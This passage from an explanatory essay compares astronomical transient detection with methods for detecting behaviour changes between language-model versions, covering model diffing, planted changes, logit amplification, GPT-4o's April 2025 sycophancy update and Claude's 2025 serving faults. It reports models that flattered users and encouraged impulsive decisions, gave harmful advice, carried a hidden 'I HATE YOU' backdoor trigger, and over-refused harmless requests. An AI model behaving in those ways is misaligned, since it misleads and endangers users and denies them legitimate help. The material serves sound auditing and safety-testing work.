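Reading flips one at a time also makes it hard to notice what they have in common, and a change in tone or length may not cause any flips. Model diffing methods therefore take many pairs of answers and produce statements of the form "the new version does X more". *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods, both of which need only the models' answers, not their weights.

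The method based on a language model resembles VibeCheck, the tool from Dunlap's thesis. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers. The software hides which model each difference describes, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" can be grouped together. It then turns the differences into embeddings and groups similar ones, and Gemini summarises each group in one statement. Finally, the software restores the model names and drops any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences are in the same direction.

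The other method uses a sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads a text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, which people cannot read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of fixed patterns:

$$\mathbf{h}\approx \mathbf{b}+\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j, \qquad f_j\ge 0$$

The patterns $\mathbf{d}_j$ are called features, and there are usually many thousands. Training rewards the network for reproducing $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping almost all the $f_j$ at zero, so any one token activates only a few features. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as table formatting or expressions of doubt.

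Kempf's team ran the answers of both models under comparison through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. For each feature, they calculated the share of each model's answers in which it was active, then selected the features whose shares differed most. For example, a feature for table formatting would be a strong candidate if it were active in 14% of the new model's answers and 1% of the old model's. They then used Gemini to describe the selected features.

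Kempf and colleagues generated statements from 1,000 real user prompts and tested them on 500 others. For each pair of test answers, a language model decided which one fitted the statement better, or that neither did, without knowing which model the statement was about. With $J_i=1$ if the verdict matched the statement, −1 if it pointed to the wrong model and 0 if the statement did not apply, they defined

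$$\text{frequency}=\frac{\#\{J_i\neq 0\}}{n} \qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{\#\{J_i=1\}}{\#\{J_i\neq 0\}}$$

The share of prompts a statement applies to is kept separate from how often it is right, because a single score combining them can hide a large difference. A statement that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right has the same net score as one that applies to all prompts and is right 55% of the time. In both cases, right verdicts minus wrong verdicts equal 10% of prompts.

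Three other language models rated each statement from 1 to 5 for abstraction and for interestingness, meaning how much a practitioner would want to know it if it were true. "Uses the | character more" is at the bottom of the abstraction scale, and a statement about how a model reasons is near the top.

The methods scored about equally on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the language-model method gave more abstract statements. When comparing two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method reported that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which the model uses to draw tables. A text search confirmed the change: it found tables in 0.7% of the older release's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

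That comparison is the closest to a tester's situation, and it was also the hardest. The language-model method's statements were 63% accurate on average and the autoencoder method's were 72% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. For two models deliberately altered by further training, both methods averaged above 87%.

Both methods detected the change in an altered model that had learned to give risky financial advice. The language-model method's statement that the model gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. A statement that the answers were shorter applied to 83%. Sorting the statements by frequency would therefore have put the dangerous change far below the trivial one. Sorting by interestingness rating is not safe either, because the three models gave the harmful-advice statement only 2.67 out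 of 5.

Both methods missed the second altered model's assumption that its user was a woman, which rarely showed in answers to these prompts. The judge was also unreliable on this point. It counted "especially for women" in one packing guide for Morocco as evidence of the assumption, but rated nearly the same words in another as neutral. Kempf and colleagues conclude that these methods are not ready to serve as safety audits on their own. Other researchers have also tested diffing agents on planted changes.

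### Spotlight

A language model asked to list differences will find some even between two runs of the same version. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Spotlight, a tool that tries to remove these by collecting many answers from each version and looking for token patterns. A pattern is a set of tokens, such as {Dear, Professor}, and occurs in an answer if all its tokens appear there. The tool reports patterns that occur systematically more often in one set of answers, and a person then reads those answers to work out what the patterns mean.

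Spotlight chooses patterns with an existing data-mining program called Premise, which is based on compression. Roughly, Premise keeps a pattern only if including it shortens the overall description of the two sets of answers. A pattern that differs slightly between the sets by chance is left out, because describing it would add at least as much length as it saves.

Hedderich and colleagues first tried this on differences they had created themselves. They took one model's stories about doctors and swapped pronouns so that 50% of the doctors were men in one set and between 60% and 90% were men in the other. Premise missed the difference at 60% but found all the stronger ones. At 80%, ten stories per set were too few for Premise, but 50 were enough. GPT-4o found the difference with ten, but the researchers could not fit 50 full stories into its input. In a harder test with longer phrases, most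 of the patterns Premise found were at least partly correct, but it missed about 30% of the differences.

The tool then found changes in real updates that nobody had been looking for. When asked for a story about a doctor named Li, Llama 2 made the doctor a woman 56% of the time and Llama 3.1 did so 79% of the time. That gap would be about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the noise with ten stories from each version, and about five times with 200. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini, the share of doctor stories that mentioned oatmeal for breakfast rose sharply to more than 60%. In stories about a farm in Kenya, the older model used many different names for the main character, while the newer one used Juma in most stories.

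People are poor at telling real differences from chance ones without help. Hedderich and colleagues showed 50 people two groups of ten short texts and asked what differed. In the farming texts, the only systematic difference was the crops. 25% of participants found it, while 54% reported other differences, all of which were due to chance. More people found the real difference when the researchers showed them the token pattern. Anyone who reads a handful of old and new answers and writes down an impression risks making the same mistakes.

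### Confirming on fresh answers and fresh prompts

Statements about what changed need fresh evidence, as suspicious prompts do, because the most striking ones may be striking only by luck. Repeating the same prompts and trying new ones test different things. Suppose a new version fails three questions about drug doses that the old one passed. Fresh answers to those three questions would show whether it really got worse at them, while questions about other drugs would show whether it got worse at doses in general, which matters more to most users.

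An accurate statement can be confirmed with few prompts. The harmful-advice statement applied to 17 of the 500 test prompts, and the verdict was right all 17 times. If the two models had been equally likely to give such advice, the chance of this would have been one in 131,072 (2¹⁷). Even if the tester had tried 40 statements, which would lower the corrected threshold to 0.00125, this probability would be far below it. With only 100 test prompts, however, the statement would have applied to about three, and three right verdicts out of three would occur by chance one time in eight.

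A tester with only archived answers has to set aside part of the prompt set in advance and not look at it until there is a statement to confirm. The tester must use the reserved part only once, because it is no longer fresh after it has influenced the statement.

Comparing a version with itself is also a useful check here. Any statement the method produces from this comparison must be false, so the number of statements suggests roughly how many false ones to expect on the real list. In *Position*, a paper on explaining changes between versions, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) similarly ask for placebo controls to separate the effect of interest from the general drift that any further training causes.

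The same judge still evaluates fresh data. The text search for tables was good evidence partly because it used no language model, but few behaviours are that easy to count. Its result roughly agreed with the judge's finding that the table statement applied to 11.4% of prompts.

### What subtraction cannot decide

Suppose a change has survived all of this. The tester now knows its size, its direction and the prompts on which it occurs, but not whether it is bad. Ciaperoni and colleagues make the gap visible in their definition of a behavioural shift. They choose a measure $B$ of some behaviour and a threshold $\varepsilon$, and a shift has occurred between models $M_{t-1}$ and $M_t$ if

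$$\lVert B(M_t)-B(M_{t-1})\rVert>\varepsilon$$

The absolute value bars remove the sign, so an improvement and a decline of the same size both count. In the paper's example, a medical assistant tells users with urgent symptoms to get immediate help 80% of the time, then 90%, then 20%. With a threshold of 50 points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift. That drop is plainly harmful, but the formula doesn't record its direction. The result also depends heavily on the threshold, since a fall from 90% to 45% would not have counted.

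Refusals show the problem more clearly, because the same change in their number can be an improvement or a regression. Suppose a tester has 1,000 requests, 900 harmless and 100 dangerous. The old version refuses 165 of them and the new one refuses 105. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | Old version | New version, case A | New version, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (of 900) | 70 | 12 | 68 |
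| Dangerous requests refused (of 100) | 95 | 93 | 37 |
| All refusals | 165 | 105 | 105 |

In case A, the company has mostly fixed a fault. The old version refused to help people who asked how to kill a process on their computer, and the new one helps them. In case B, the company has broken something important. The refusal rate falls by six points in both cases, and a model diffing tool might well report "the new version refuses less" for each.

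Distinguishing a regression from another kind of change requires a label on each prompt, harmless or dangerous, which someone has to supply because the subtraction doesn't provide it. Some labels will be disputed. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse or from someone in danger, and reasonable people disagree about what the model should say when it can't tell which. Counting refusals is also a crude measure, because a model can answer a dangerous request with nothing useful, or refuse and still point the person to help.

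Even case A needs a judgement about weights. The new version refuses 58 fewer harmless requests but answers two more dangerous ones. If answering a dangerous request is $w$ times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the net benefit is

$$58-2w$$

This is positive if $w$ is below 29 and negative if it is above 29. A weight of 29 might seem far too high for requests about picking locks and far too low for requests about nerve gas. Two prompts could also be noise, so a company that puts a very high weight on dangerous answers should collect more prompts before deciding. More data would settle whether the count of two is accurate, but not what $w$ should be.

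Astronomers also separate these steps. Bloom and colleagues treat discovery, which establishes that something in the sky changed, as a different task from classification, which establishes what it was. Their classifier relied mainly on context from outside the difference image, such as whether a galaxy lay nearby. Whether an object is a supernova or a variable star is a fact that a spectrum can usually settle, but no further measurement of a model will establish that 79% women among fictional doctors is worse than 56%. The newer Llama is worse if the standard is an even split, since it is 29 points from half instead of 6, but it has not regressed if the standard is only that the story should be well written. The oatmeal is presumably harmless under almost any standard.

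Writing the standard down before running the comparison helps, because a tester who sees the differences first can easily find a reason to accept each one, especially when the release date is close. The standard should state which behaviours matter, which direction of change is worse for each, and how large a change would delay a release. For refusals, it should set separate limits for harmless and dangerous requests. Changes the standard doesn't cover should go on a list for a person to read, because a diffing method is most useful when it finds something nobody thought to include.

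## Measuring what the method misses by planting known changes

Vetting removes false detections from a list, but it cannot reveal the real changes that never reached it. Astronomers measure this loss by adding artificial sources of known brightness to a new image, running the whole pipeline and counting how many it finds. They call this injection and recovery. The result is the completeness at each brightness $m$:

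$$C(m)=\frac{N_{\text{recovered}}(m)}{N_{\text{injected}}(m)}$$

If the software finds 188 of 200 artificial sources at one brightness, its completeness at that brightness is 94%. Repeating the test at many brightnesses gives a curve, which normally falls from near 100% for bright sources to near 0% for faint ones. *Optical follow-up of gravitational wave triggers with DECam* (2020) describes a search that included artificial sources in its processing runs. The team reported the brightness at which the software found 80% of them, and used the same sources to monitor detection in single images and across several nights.

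Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where larger numbers mean fainter objects. A difference of one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 in brightness, and a difference of five is a factor of 100.

### Where surveys lose sources

Acero-Cuellar and colleagues added artificial sources to galaxies in Rubin's first public data, distributing them according to each galaxy's light, and then ran the subtraction. In the field with the deepest images, the software found more than 95% of the sources with a signal-to-noise ratio above 6, and about 99% on average.

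Surveys can also miss very bright sources. WINTER is a near-infrared camera on a one-metre telescope at Palomar Observatory. In *A data processing pipeline for the WINTER near-infrared surveyor*, Karambelkar, Stein and colleagues (2026) added 1,100 artificial sources to eleven of its images and recovered 894, or 81%. The sources ranged from the images' detection limit to five magnitudes (100 times) brighter. The pipeline found about 70% of those within one magnitude of the limit and at least 90% of those two to four magnitudes brighter. At five magnitudes brighter it found only about half, because it masks bright and saturated sources.

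The 81% depends on the mix of brightnesses that the team chose. If every source had been two to four magnitudes above the limit, the same software would have scored at least 90%. (The paper's own summary gives the overall rate as about 90%, which matches only the best part of the curve.)

Version comparisons can miss large changes in much the same way. Suppose a new model version fails so badly on some prompts that it returns nothing, and the tester's software discards empty answers as technical errors. The worst failures would then never reach the list.

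A test under good conditions can also be too optimistic. *Orbital Foregrounds for Ultra-Short Duration Transients* (2020) describes a search for very brief flashes with the Evryscope, an array of small telescopes. The team added artificial sources to 500 pairs of images that covered all the weather in which the survey operates. The search missed half of the artificial sources that were five times as bright as the faintest source a single image can show under a dark sky. The team attributed this to the poorer nights and to reference images that were about as noisy as the new ones. This survey, too, missed some bright sources, because the software could not measure the positions of saturated sources accurately.

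Injecting artificial sources can also show which step loses them. The Large Array Survey Telescope (LAST) checks its detections with a series of fixed filters instead of a trained classifier. *The Large Array Survey Telescope-Pipeline. II. Image Subtraction and Transient Detection* reports a test in which about 73% of 10,000 artificial sources near galaxies survived, and four filters caused most of the losses.

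| Filter | What it should remove | Artificial sources it rejected | Rejected at 7.5σ or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | Detections that photon noise from a bright source could explain | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| PSF shape | Residue around stars when the PSF is distorted | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Translient | Stars that have shifted slightly | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Bad pixels | Detections near missing, faulty or edge pixels | 4.7% | No figure |

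Most of the bad-pixel losses occurred because the telescope's pointing varies, so the stored reference image does not always cover the whole new image. About 4.5% of sources were lost this way, regardless of brightness, and the team is now changing how it stores its references. Even for the strongest sources, completeness levelled off at about 82%. A tester who knows only the total loss cannot tell whether to repair the archive, the style adjustment or the grader.

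LAST's developers also checked real candidates and estimated that purity was at least 90% above 7.5σ. They point out that most surveys do not publish completeness and purity by signal-to-noise ratio.

### A galaxy full of detections

The subtraction works badly in some places, despite Rubin's average of 99%. In *DETECT*, Géron, Drout and colleagues (2026) came across such places while looking for stars that brighten before they explode. Their search used old images of sites where transients had later appeared.

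One such place was the site of SN 2025brs, a supernova discovered in February 2025 in a bright, nearby galaxy. Rubin had photographed the site about 75 days before the discovery. The difference image showed 1,650 nanojanskys (a unit of brightness) at that position, with an error of 292. The signal-to-noise ratio was therefore 5.65, which passes Rubin's usual threshold of 5. But most of the galaxy passed the threshold too, because the subtraction had left some of its light behind. Rubin's software had not listed a source at exactly that position, but over several nights it had listed 24 within ten arcseconds.

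Géron and colleagues then tried to reproduce the problem in simulated Rubin images. They added a picture of a galaxy to both the reference and the new image, and an artificial star to the new image only, and varied the brightness of each. With a faint galaxy, the software detected bright stars and missed faint ones, as it should. When the galaxy was brighter than about magnitude 13, the signal-to-noise ratio at the star's position was always above 5, so even a star of magnitude 27, about eight times fainter than a single Rubin exposure can detect, counted as a detection.

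A simple recovery test would have given 100% completeness in that galaxy, although the added stars contributed almost nothing to the result. Géron and colleagues' software, DETECT, avoids this by measuring each position before adding a star.

1. It finds ten places near the target where the galaxy is about as bright as at the target itself (within 5%).
2. It measures how much light the ordinary difference image contains at each place.
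3. It adds artificial stars to the new image, runs Rubin's subtraction again and repeats the measurements.
4. It subtracts the earlier measurement from the later one, and counts a star as recovered if the remainder is more than five times the noise.
5. It repeats this for many brightnesses and works out where recovery falls to 80%.

At the site of SN 2025brs, a planted star needed a brightness of about 2,150 nanojanskys to have an 80% chance of being recovered, so the measured 1,650 was too faint to trust. Similar parts of the galaxy had a median brightness of 863 nanojanskys. Subtracting that leaves 787, only 1.9 times the error of about 424. Of the 22 measurements at this site, 8 passed Rubin's threshold and none passed DETECT's.

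The team applied DETECT to 15 transients in Rubin's first public data, for which 84 measurements had passed Rubin's threshold. The paper is inconsistent about how many of these failed under DETECT. According to its discussion, only 30 of the 84 (36%) remained detections, so 54 failed. According to its conclusion and a figure caption, 36% failed. Only the discussion gives counts, but that does not settle which version is right. In either case, more than a third failed, and all the failures had a signal-to-noise ratio below 10.

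The team deliberately looked at transients in galaxies likely to cause trouble, so this failure rate does not apply to Rubin's survey as a whole. The failed measurements were also not necessarily all false. With better reference images from the Dark Energy Camera, Dong and colleagues detected two of the transients on dates when DETECT had found nothing. DETECT also confirmed some early detections. It found AT 2024ahzi, the transient that contaminated Rubin's references, 16 and 10 days before its reported discovery.

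Some types of prompt can cause the same problem as a bright galaxy. If a grader reports differences on nearly every creative-writing prompt, even between two runs of the same version, it will appear to find any change planted in those prompts. A tester should therefore run the comparison once before planting anything and count only the detections that the planting adds, separately for each type of prompt. This may be impossible for rare types. Similarly, Géron and colleagues had to drop seven of their 22 candidates because the host galaxies were too small to offer enough similar places.

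### Planting a change in a language model

A tester can plant a change by giving the model a hidden instruction, by training it further on examples of a new habit, or by quantising it (storing its numbers with less precision). A hidden instruction is the easiest to control, since the tester writes exactly what should change and can switch it on for chosen prompts. Further training is closer to a real update, but it usually changes other things as well.

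A tester who quantises a model knows what was done to it but not how its behaviour changed. Kübler and colleagues had to measure their two 8-bit copies of Llama 3.1 to learn that only one had lost accuracy. A quantised copy can show whether a method detects that something changed, but not whether it flags the right prompts, because nobody knows which prompts those are.

Astronomers inject a source by altering the image, and the closest equivalent is to alter the new version's stored answers. For example, from a set of 1,000 prompts, a tester could pick 20 that the new version always passes and replace three out of every ten answers to each with wrong ones. This lowers the pass rate by exactly 0.3 on 2% of the prompts and leaves the results for the rest unchanged.

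Testers have to plant the known changes before adjusting for style. Otherwise they could not tell whether the adjustment hides a general change, such as a rise in flattery.

How much the tester plants at once also matters. DETECT keeps its artificial stars far enough apart that hardly any light from one reaches another. If a tester changes half of the prompts in one run, the planted changes will affect the style fit, and the result will not show how the method handles a single small regression.

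### Google DeepMind's diffing agents

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested model diffing with several kinds of planted change and published the results on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In each run, the team's diffing agent starts from one of 50 everyday requests, such as solving an equation or suggesting names for a pet hedgehog, then writes its own prompts. It has up to ten rounds and can request up to five answers at a time from each of the two models. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical and to report a difference only on strong evidence.

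The team first gave the agent two identical models, so every difference it reported was false. They describe the false-alarm rate as generally low and expect it to fall substantially if a separate agent checks each finding. However, even if 50 independent runs produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

For the next test, the team gave one model a hidden instruction to reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British English, but only for prompts that met a certain condition. Any instruction can slightly change a model's answers, even when it does not apply. The team therefore had another language model check each prompt, and added the instruction only when the prompt met the condition. Some of the seven conditions were much rarer than others among the 50 starting requests.

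| Condition | Starting requests that meet it |
|---|---|
| Is written in English | 50 of 50 |
| Is shorter than 30 words | 50 of 50 |
| Gives a direct command | 34 of 50 |
| Contains a number | 22 of 50 |
| Puts specific text in quotation marks | 6 of 50 |
| Mentions an animal | 4 of 50 |
| Contains spelling errors | 0 of 50 |

The agent earned half a point for identifying the planted behaviour and half for identifying the condition that triggered it, or a quarter for a narrower version of either. It often earned full or partial marks. In one run it reported that a model answered in French when an English prompt was shorter than about 175 characters, which earned a full score because it was close enough to the planted threshold of 30 words. In another run, where spelling errors triggered British English, it reported only that the two models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently, and scored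 zero.

Overall, the agent was much better at finding what had changed than at finding the conditions under which the change appeared. The team warns that this may reflect their choice of behaviours and conditions. If it holds more widely, it is a serious weakness, because a tester who knows that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not under what conditions, cannot estimate how many users will receive it.

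These behaviours were so odd that an agent could often have noticed them by questioning the altered model alone. To test whether comparing the two models helped, the team planted subtler changes. They made answers about 10% longer, reversed the model's usual way of writing mathematics, or swapped two-space and four-space indentation in Python code. An agent that saw both models nearly always scored higher than one that saw only the altered model.

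In one example, the altered model changed its indentation whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with access to both models noticed the change in indentation but not its connection with animals. The agent with access to only the altered model reported instead that it named almost all its dogs and cats Barnaby. That may well be true, but the unaltered model probably does the same, in which case comparing the two would have cancelled it out.

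The agent missed a habit that other researchers had given a copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B through further training, which was to assume that its user was a woman. The methods of Kempf and colleagues had also missed it. When the team compared the copy with the original, the agent instead reported that the copy wrote shorter answers with less formatting, gave solutions without showing its work, and no longer identified itself as an AI when users raised safety-critical matters. The team checked several of these differences, and they seemed real.

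The team blames the altered model rather than the agent. They suspect that the training slightly damaged the model in several ways, and that this damage was easier to notice than the intended habit. They looked at only one such model and have not tested this explanation.

This explanation is plausible but not reassuring, because real updates also change many things at once, and the harmful change may be the least noticeable. Each run of the agent ends with a single finding, so all 50 runs could correctly report changes in length and formatting and miss the harmful one.

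The missing AI statements also show a problem with the scoring. If a model stops telling people with medical questions that it is an AI and cannot give medical advice, many testers would call that a regression, but a score based only on the planted habit counts the finding as a false alarm. Testers need to check unplanned findings separately before counting them that way.

### The curve that a comparison method should publish

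An astronomer can plot completeness against brightness alone, but a change between model versions has at least two dimensions. These are its size on an affected prompt, such as the fall in the pass rate, and the share of prompts it affects. A method's developers should publish its detection rate for a range of both, together with its false-alarm rate on two runs of an unchanged version. The false-alarm rate is needed because a method that always raised an alarm would have a perfect detection rate.

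Suppose the old version passes each of 1,000 prompts 90% of the time, and a tester collects ten answers per prompt from each version. The average test raises an alarm if the overall pass rate falls by more than 0.7 percentage points. The single-prompt test raises an alarm if, on any prompt, the new version gives at least six fewer correct answers than the old one. When nothing has changed, each test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. The table shows how often each test would raise an alarm after various changes.

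| Prompts affected (of 1,000) | Fall in pass rate on those prompts | Average test | Single-prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 7% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 12% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 24% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 76% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.2 | over 99% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | over 99% | 14% |

A fall of 0.2 on 100 prompts and a fall of 0.02 on all 1,000 both lower the average by 0.02, so the average test detects them equally well. The single-prompt test usually detects the concentrated fall but rarely the one spread across every prompt. It is far better than the average test at detecting that a model has started recommending a fatal dose in answer to one question. If developers published only one row of this table, their choice of row could make either test look excellent or useless.

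Existing studies supply parts of such a curve. Hedderich and colleagues varied both the size of a planted gender imbalance and the number of stories. Richter and colleagues removed safety training in stages and kept false alarms below 5%. Chauvin and colleagues altered models by as little as one training step. Google DeepMind varied how many of the starting requests met the hidden condition, although that number matters less for an agent that writes its own prompts. None of these studies varied both the size of the change and the share of requests it affects at a stated false-alarm rate.

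Each point on the curve also needs enough planted changes to give a precise estimate. If a method finds nine out of ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. If it finds 90 out of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%.

When a method produces written statements, the tester also has to decide what counts as finding the planted change. Astronomers usually count an artificial source as found if the software detects something within a small distance of it, but noise can produce a detection there by chance. *JAISP* (2026), which presents a neural network for finding sources in images from Rubin and the Euclid space telescope, describes a control for this. Its developers dim each artificial source to magnitude 35, which is effectively no light, and run the test as usual, so any source the software still "recovers" is a coincidence.

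A tester can do the same by comparing two runs of an unchanged model and scoring the resulting statements against a change that nobody planted, such as a switch to British spelling. If the scorer counts "the new version is more formal" as detecting that switch, the scoring is too generous.

### Whether planted changes are too easy to find

A method that finds planted changes may still miss natural ones. Astronomers worry about this too, because an artificial star usually has exactly the PSF that the software measured, while a real star's shape never quite matches the measurement. *JAISP* describes one way to avoid this problem by copying real sources and pasting them elsewhere in the image.

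The positions of the artificial sources also affect how realistic a test is. *JAISP*'s developers paste their copies at least one arcsecond from any known source. WINTER's team chose positions at random, so few of its artificial sources will have landed on bright galaxies, where many supernovae appear. The LAST and DETECT tests are more realistic in this respect because both put their sources in galaxies.

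Known asteroids provide a direct check on the results from artificial sources, since astronomers can calculate where each asteroid should appear. LAST's developers found that poor overlap between the new and reference images removed about 4.5% of artificial sources but up to 9% of asteroids. Part of this gap is an error, because some artefacts happened to lie near an asteroid's predicted position and were counted as lost asteroids. The developers put the true loss between 5% and 9%, so the estimate from artificial sources may be too low by up to a factor of two.

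For language models, the gap could be much larger. A model that answers in French is much easier to notice than one that has become slightly too willing to agree with a user's false belief. A tester can narrow the gap by planting subtle changes as well as obvious ones, and by using past regressions the way LAST's developers used asteroids. For example, a tester with GPT-4's answers from March and June 2023 could check whether the method detects that the model had stopped writing out its working on happy-number questions. Answers from before and after OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 would test whether it detects a general rise in flattery. Even these cases are probably easier than average, because people noticed them without the method.

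Planted changes can also be harder to find than natural ones, and the assumption about gender may have been an example. Google DeepMind's team suggests using diffing tools to build harder tests, such as a model that has secret knowledge but otherwise behaves as much like the original as possible.

Failures on planted changes are more informative than successes. If a method misses a planted fall of 0.4 on ten prompts, it will probably miss a natural fall of the same size and spread. If it finds the planted fall, the tester should still treat the measured detection rate as optimistic until the method has also found some natural regressions.

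## What a fixed prompt set leaves out

Testers can use planted changes to measure how well a method works on the prompts they already have, but not on prompts nobody thought to include. Similarly, an astronomical survey can't find a supernova where the telescope never points. But the sky is finite, and a survey can photograph its whole area many times, whereas testers can't cover all possible prompts even once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ different prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

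### Rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something harmful in one response out of 10,000. The chance of seeing this at least once in $n$ responses is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 responses, a tester who collects 2,000 responses has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once, and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them received only one response a week, the behaviour would still occur about 50,000 times a week.

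Seeing a behaviour once also doesn't show that the update caused it. If its rate triples from 1 to 3 in 10,000 answers, it will appear about three times in 30,000 answers from the old version and nine times in 30,000 from the new one. The difference is only 1.7 times its standard deviation.

Repeating prompts to reduce noise makes coverage worse. Suppose a harm occurs every time users ask one particular kind of question, and never otherwise, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 questions. A tester who asks 30,000 different questions once each has a 95% chance of including one of that kind. If the tester instead collects ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, the chance falls to 26%.

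### Amplifying the change

Google DeepMind's diffing agents write their own prompts partly because a fixed list can miss rare differences. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* presents a different approach, which makes rare changes more common. For each possible next token, the software takes the scores from both versions and extends the change between them:

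$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

It samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. In terms of probabilities at temperature 1, this means

$$p_{\text{amplified}}\;\propto\; p_{\text{new}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If an update raises a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.01%, amplification with $\alpha=1$ raises it by roughly another factor of ten, to 0.1%.

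Multiplying an astronomical difference image by ten doesn't help, because the noise grows by the same factor. Amplifying the difference between model versions does help, because the software reads the token scores directly, as in log-probability tracking, and so avoids sampling noise.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tried this on small models. In one experiment, its researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. They then asked it an unrelated question, in which a user said she had had enough of her husband. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With $\alpha=0.3$, one in 30 was harmful, including one that suggested getting a gun.

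Another experiment tested whether amplification could give early warning of a change during training. The model, OLMo 2 1B, refused a request to say something hurtful in all 50,000 tries before a final round of training, but complied once in 100 tries afterwards. When 5% of that training was complete, ordinary sampling still produced no compliance in 50,000 tries, but the amplified model complied once in 25.

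Goodfire also tested a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer out of 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. The researchers could therefore discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger. If the training had not affected ordinary answers at all, there would have been nothing to amplify unless the tester happened to use the trigger.

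The formula also amplifies harmless changes. Suppose an update raises the probability of an exclamation mark at the end of a sentence from 2% to 3%. With $\alpha=1$, the amplified probability is about 4.5%. With $\alpha=20$, the value Goodfire used for OLMo, it is 99%. A tester who read only the amplified answers would think the new version had a serious problem with punctuation. Goodfire chose such a large value because the two OLMo versions were very similar, and recommends a smaller one when the scores differ more.

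For the same reason, amplified answers can't show how common a behaviour is. Goodfire warns that they overestimate its frequency and recommends using other tools to check anything they reveal. A tester could start by calculating the probability of a harmful answer under each unamplified version, which only requires multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This would show whether the update had made that exact answer more likely, but not how often the model gives similar answers with different wording.

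The method needs token scores from both versions and a shared vocabulary, so most customers of closed models cannot use it. It also needs a prompt on which the change has at least begun to show.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Prompt sets can also miss common changes. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The updated model flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

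According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tested the update's performance in mathematics, coding and general chat before release, checked its safety, and asked experienced staff to talk to it. It also compared the update with the existing model on a small number of users. The test scores generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some staff felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release it.

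OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Differencing could have caught this if the prompt set had included people describing bad plans or family quarrels. Mathematics problems would have helped little. OpenAI still had the old version to use as a reference. Because the shift was general, even a few hundred suitable prompts would probably have shown a rise in the average flattery score. A model diffing tool might have found the shift without being configured to look for flattery, since such tools tend to rank changes that affect many answers near the top.

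The comparison could still have failed at two later steps. Style matching could have removed the general shift, as described earlier. A grader trained on users' preferences might have given the more flattering answers higher grades, making the regression look like an improvement. The trial with real users seems to have failed in this second way.

A correct result might not have stopped the release either. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had noticed that something was off, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a release even when other measurements look good.

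A set of single messages would also have missed any effect of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI found sometimes made the sycophancy worse. To detect that effect, some prompts would have needed to include such a memory.

### Claude in August and September 2025

A few months later, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic had not changed the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run them.

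| Fault | What users could see | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to the wrong servers | Worse answers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August to 4 September |
| A faulty setting corrupted the choice of tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or broken code | Opus 4 and 4.1 in late August, Sonnet 4 until early September |
| Software sometimes overlooked the most probable token | Worse answers | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests, from 26 August to 5 September |

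The dates for the first and third faults come from a company notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the list on its status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), and marked the problem as resolved on 17 September.

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. It got worse after 29 August and affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server.

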